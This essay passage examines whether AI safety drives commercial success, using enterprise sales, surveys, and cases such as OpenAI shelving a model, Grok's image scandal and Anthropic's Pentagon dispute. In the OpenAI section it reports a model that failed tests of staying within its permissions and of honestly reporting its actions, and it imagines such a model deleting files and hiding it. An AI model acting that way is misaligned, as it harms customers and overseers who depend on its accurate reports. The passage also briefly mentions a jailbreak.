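Sales figures don't show why customers bought. The best testimony that safety mattered to them comes from a Salesforce executive, who told Kahn that clients in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its model, Claude, was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support this view. However, the executive is not a neutral source, because Salesforce has invested in Anthropic.

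Most of the other customers in Kahn's article chose Claude for what it could do. Figma, which makes design software, picked it for one product because it wrote better code, and kept using OpenAI's and Google's models for others. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some spreadsheet and presentation work. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Amazon also made Claude easy for its many cloud customers to buy.

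Even a careful buyer may value capability more than safety. Suppose a company gives an AI model a million tasks a year, each worth $10 if the model completes it. A model that completes 2% more of them is worth an extra $200,000 a year. A safer model that halves a 1% yearly risk of a $5 million leak is worth only an extra $25,000 a year. The company will notice the completed tasks every day, but it may never know that it avoided a leak. A bank with far more to lose from a leak could prefer the safer model.

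Price seems to have mattered less than capability so far. In late 2025 rival models cost much less than Claude, but most companies would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on important work. Kahn writes that this could change if the models become more alike. Similar models would provide a good test of whether safety sells, because Anthropic could then keep charging more only if customers valued something other than accuracy.

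Anthropic's leaders don't always describe safety as good for business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the company was under great commercial pressure, made harder by "all this safety stuff" (Fortune, 2026). In early 2026, Anthropic amended one of its core safety principles. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. If every safety commitment paid for itself, Anthropic would have had less reason to change one as competition grew.

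### The model OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The model could do more complex tasks with less help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed safety was the reason.

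*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it reported its actions honestly. Both faults would hurt paying customers, because a company can hardly give a model access to its files if the model might delete some without permission and then hide it. OpenAI's decision therefore fits the prediction that sellers take most care to avoid harming their own customers.

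OpenAI may have had other reasons. It may have feared lawsuits or new regulation, or its safety staff may have thought a release would be wrong. It had also promised a "safety-first" approach that summer after failures in its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), so another failure would have been especially embarrassing.

The decision probably did little harm to OpenAI's business. The company could keep selling its existing models, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the planned date. A much longer delay, like the Comet's, while a rival sold something clearly better, would be better evidence of how much OpenAI will give up for safety.

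### What consumers say they would pay

Consumer surveys suggest that trust affects whether people will pay for AI more than how much they will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI help with various parts of their lives. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something, and their odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee were about 1.5 times as high. If half of a less trusting group would pay a monthly fee, about 60% of a more trusting group would. But among people who would pay, those who trusted AI more did not offer significantly more.

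The study measured trust in AI in general, so it can't show what people would pay for a safer product. People who find AI useful may also both trust it more and be more willing to pay for it. The median offer was $8.99 a month for help at work, but only $2 for mental health and emotional support. A company serving vulnerable users would therefore have little subscription revenue to spend on protecting them.

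Consumers seem willing to pay for privacy, the closest quality to safety that researchers have priced. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, a survey of 1,999 American users, people would pay $9.45 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations when the task wasn't sensitive and $15.24 when it was highly sensitive. But only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices in the experiment, more than any privacy feature.

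The same survey suggests that trust may do little for market share. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users and ChatGPT for 58%. Of Claude's users, 76% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with only 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Using Claude may have made people trust it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start using it.

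A published score might help buyers who can't judge an AI product themselves. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, ran an experiment in which people could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. With no information, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid the bad ones. The improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

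Even when they had all the information, people handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they earned about 20% less than they could have. Scores may therefore move customers from bad AI products to good ones without persuading many more people to use AI. The experiment measured accuracy, which helps the user directly, and buyers might give much less weight to a score for how well a product protects strangers.

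### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Families sued it after the deaths of underage users. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million.

This fits the prediction that harm to vulnerable users costs a company more in court than in lost customers, but Character.AI had other problems besides the lawsuits. Its founders had left for Google in 2024, and large AI companies offered chatbots that could also play characters. In November 2025 Character.AI also stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, which removed customers who had not chosen to leave, much as grounding planes removes passengers.

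Investors had also valued Character.AI during a boom, so part of the fall in its value may have been unrelated to safety. The buyer apparently expected enough adults to stay, because the company says the service will keep running. Measuring customers' reaction would require comparing how adults' use of Character.AI and of similar services changed after each lawsuit.

### Grok's growth during a scandal

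In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, flooded X with near-nude images of real people, made without their consent. Some of the images showed minors. Most of the victims were not Grok users, so, judging by the precedents, few customers would leave.

Grok gained users instead. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites data from the research firm Apptopia showing that Grok's share of daily American chatbot app users rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January. Its share had grown by an average of less than one percentage point a month over the previous 11 months. Daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January.

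Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gives the January share as 17.8%, also from Apptopia. The two figures are consistent if Reuters counted only Grok, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, whose shares in its report add up to 100%.

An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason for Grok's growth. News coverage also gave it free publicity, and some people presumably downloaded it to make such images, so for them the lack of a safeguard was a selling point. The data can't separate these explanations, but they rule out a large net loss of American users that month. Some users may still have left in disgust, with new ones more than replacing them.

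Governments reacted more strongly than customers. Several opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X then stopped Grok's account on the network from producing the images, but Reuters found in February that the chatbot still produced them when asked.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Consumers sometimes reward a company for protecting other people. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It lost its contract on February 27, and *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it on a deal worth up to $200 million. On February 28 Claude topped Apple's US App Store rankings, though it did not pass ChatGPT in daily US downloads until March 2.

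*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from Sensor Tower, an outside research firm. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday, February 27 and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. Its in-app subscription revenue rose about 60% over the same period. Nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT from their phones on Saturday as on Friday.

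These increases look large partly because Claude started small, with a mobile audience one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's. Claude's daily US users rose by about 27% from Thursday to Sunday. If the ratio between the two audiences was similar in the United States, the whole rise would equal less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's audience there. ChatGPT's website visits fell 17%, but that figure seems to compare a Sunday with the Monday before, when more people would have been at work.

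ChatGPT was also losing market share long before the dispute. Its share of the US chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). Even so, it passed one billion monthly users in May 2026.

Claude's gains lasted longer than the news coverage. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of people paying for Claude rose about 75% between January and mid-May, based on card payments by about 28 million Americans compiled by the analysis firm Indagari. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise to late January through February, mostly before Anthropic lost the contract. It attributes the rise to new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute. ChatGPT also kept more of its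 new users than Claude did.

Some people may also have downloaded Claude to protest against President Trump, who, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), had attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company". Even so, the dispute made a difference between two AI companies unusually easy to see. A company that gives up a large contract is also more believable than one that advertises its principles.

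Most new subscribers chose the $20-a-month plan, which costs $240 a year. It would take about 830,000 of them subscribing for a year to replace $200 million of revenue, and more to make up for any business customers that left because the Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic. The $200 million was an upper limit, and it is only about 0.3% of the annualized revenue Anthropic had reached by August, so the company could afford to lose it.

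In June the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models because of a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. One of the models had gone on sale three days earlier. The Next Web suggests that this clash also helped Claude with consumers, but its card data end in mid-May, too early to show any effect. The order resembled an aircraft grounding more than a boycott, because customers who still wanted the models could not use them.
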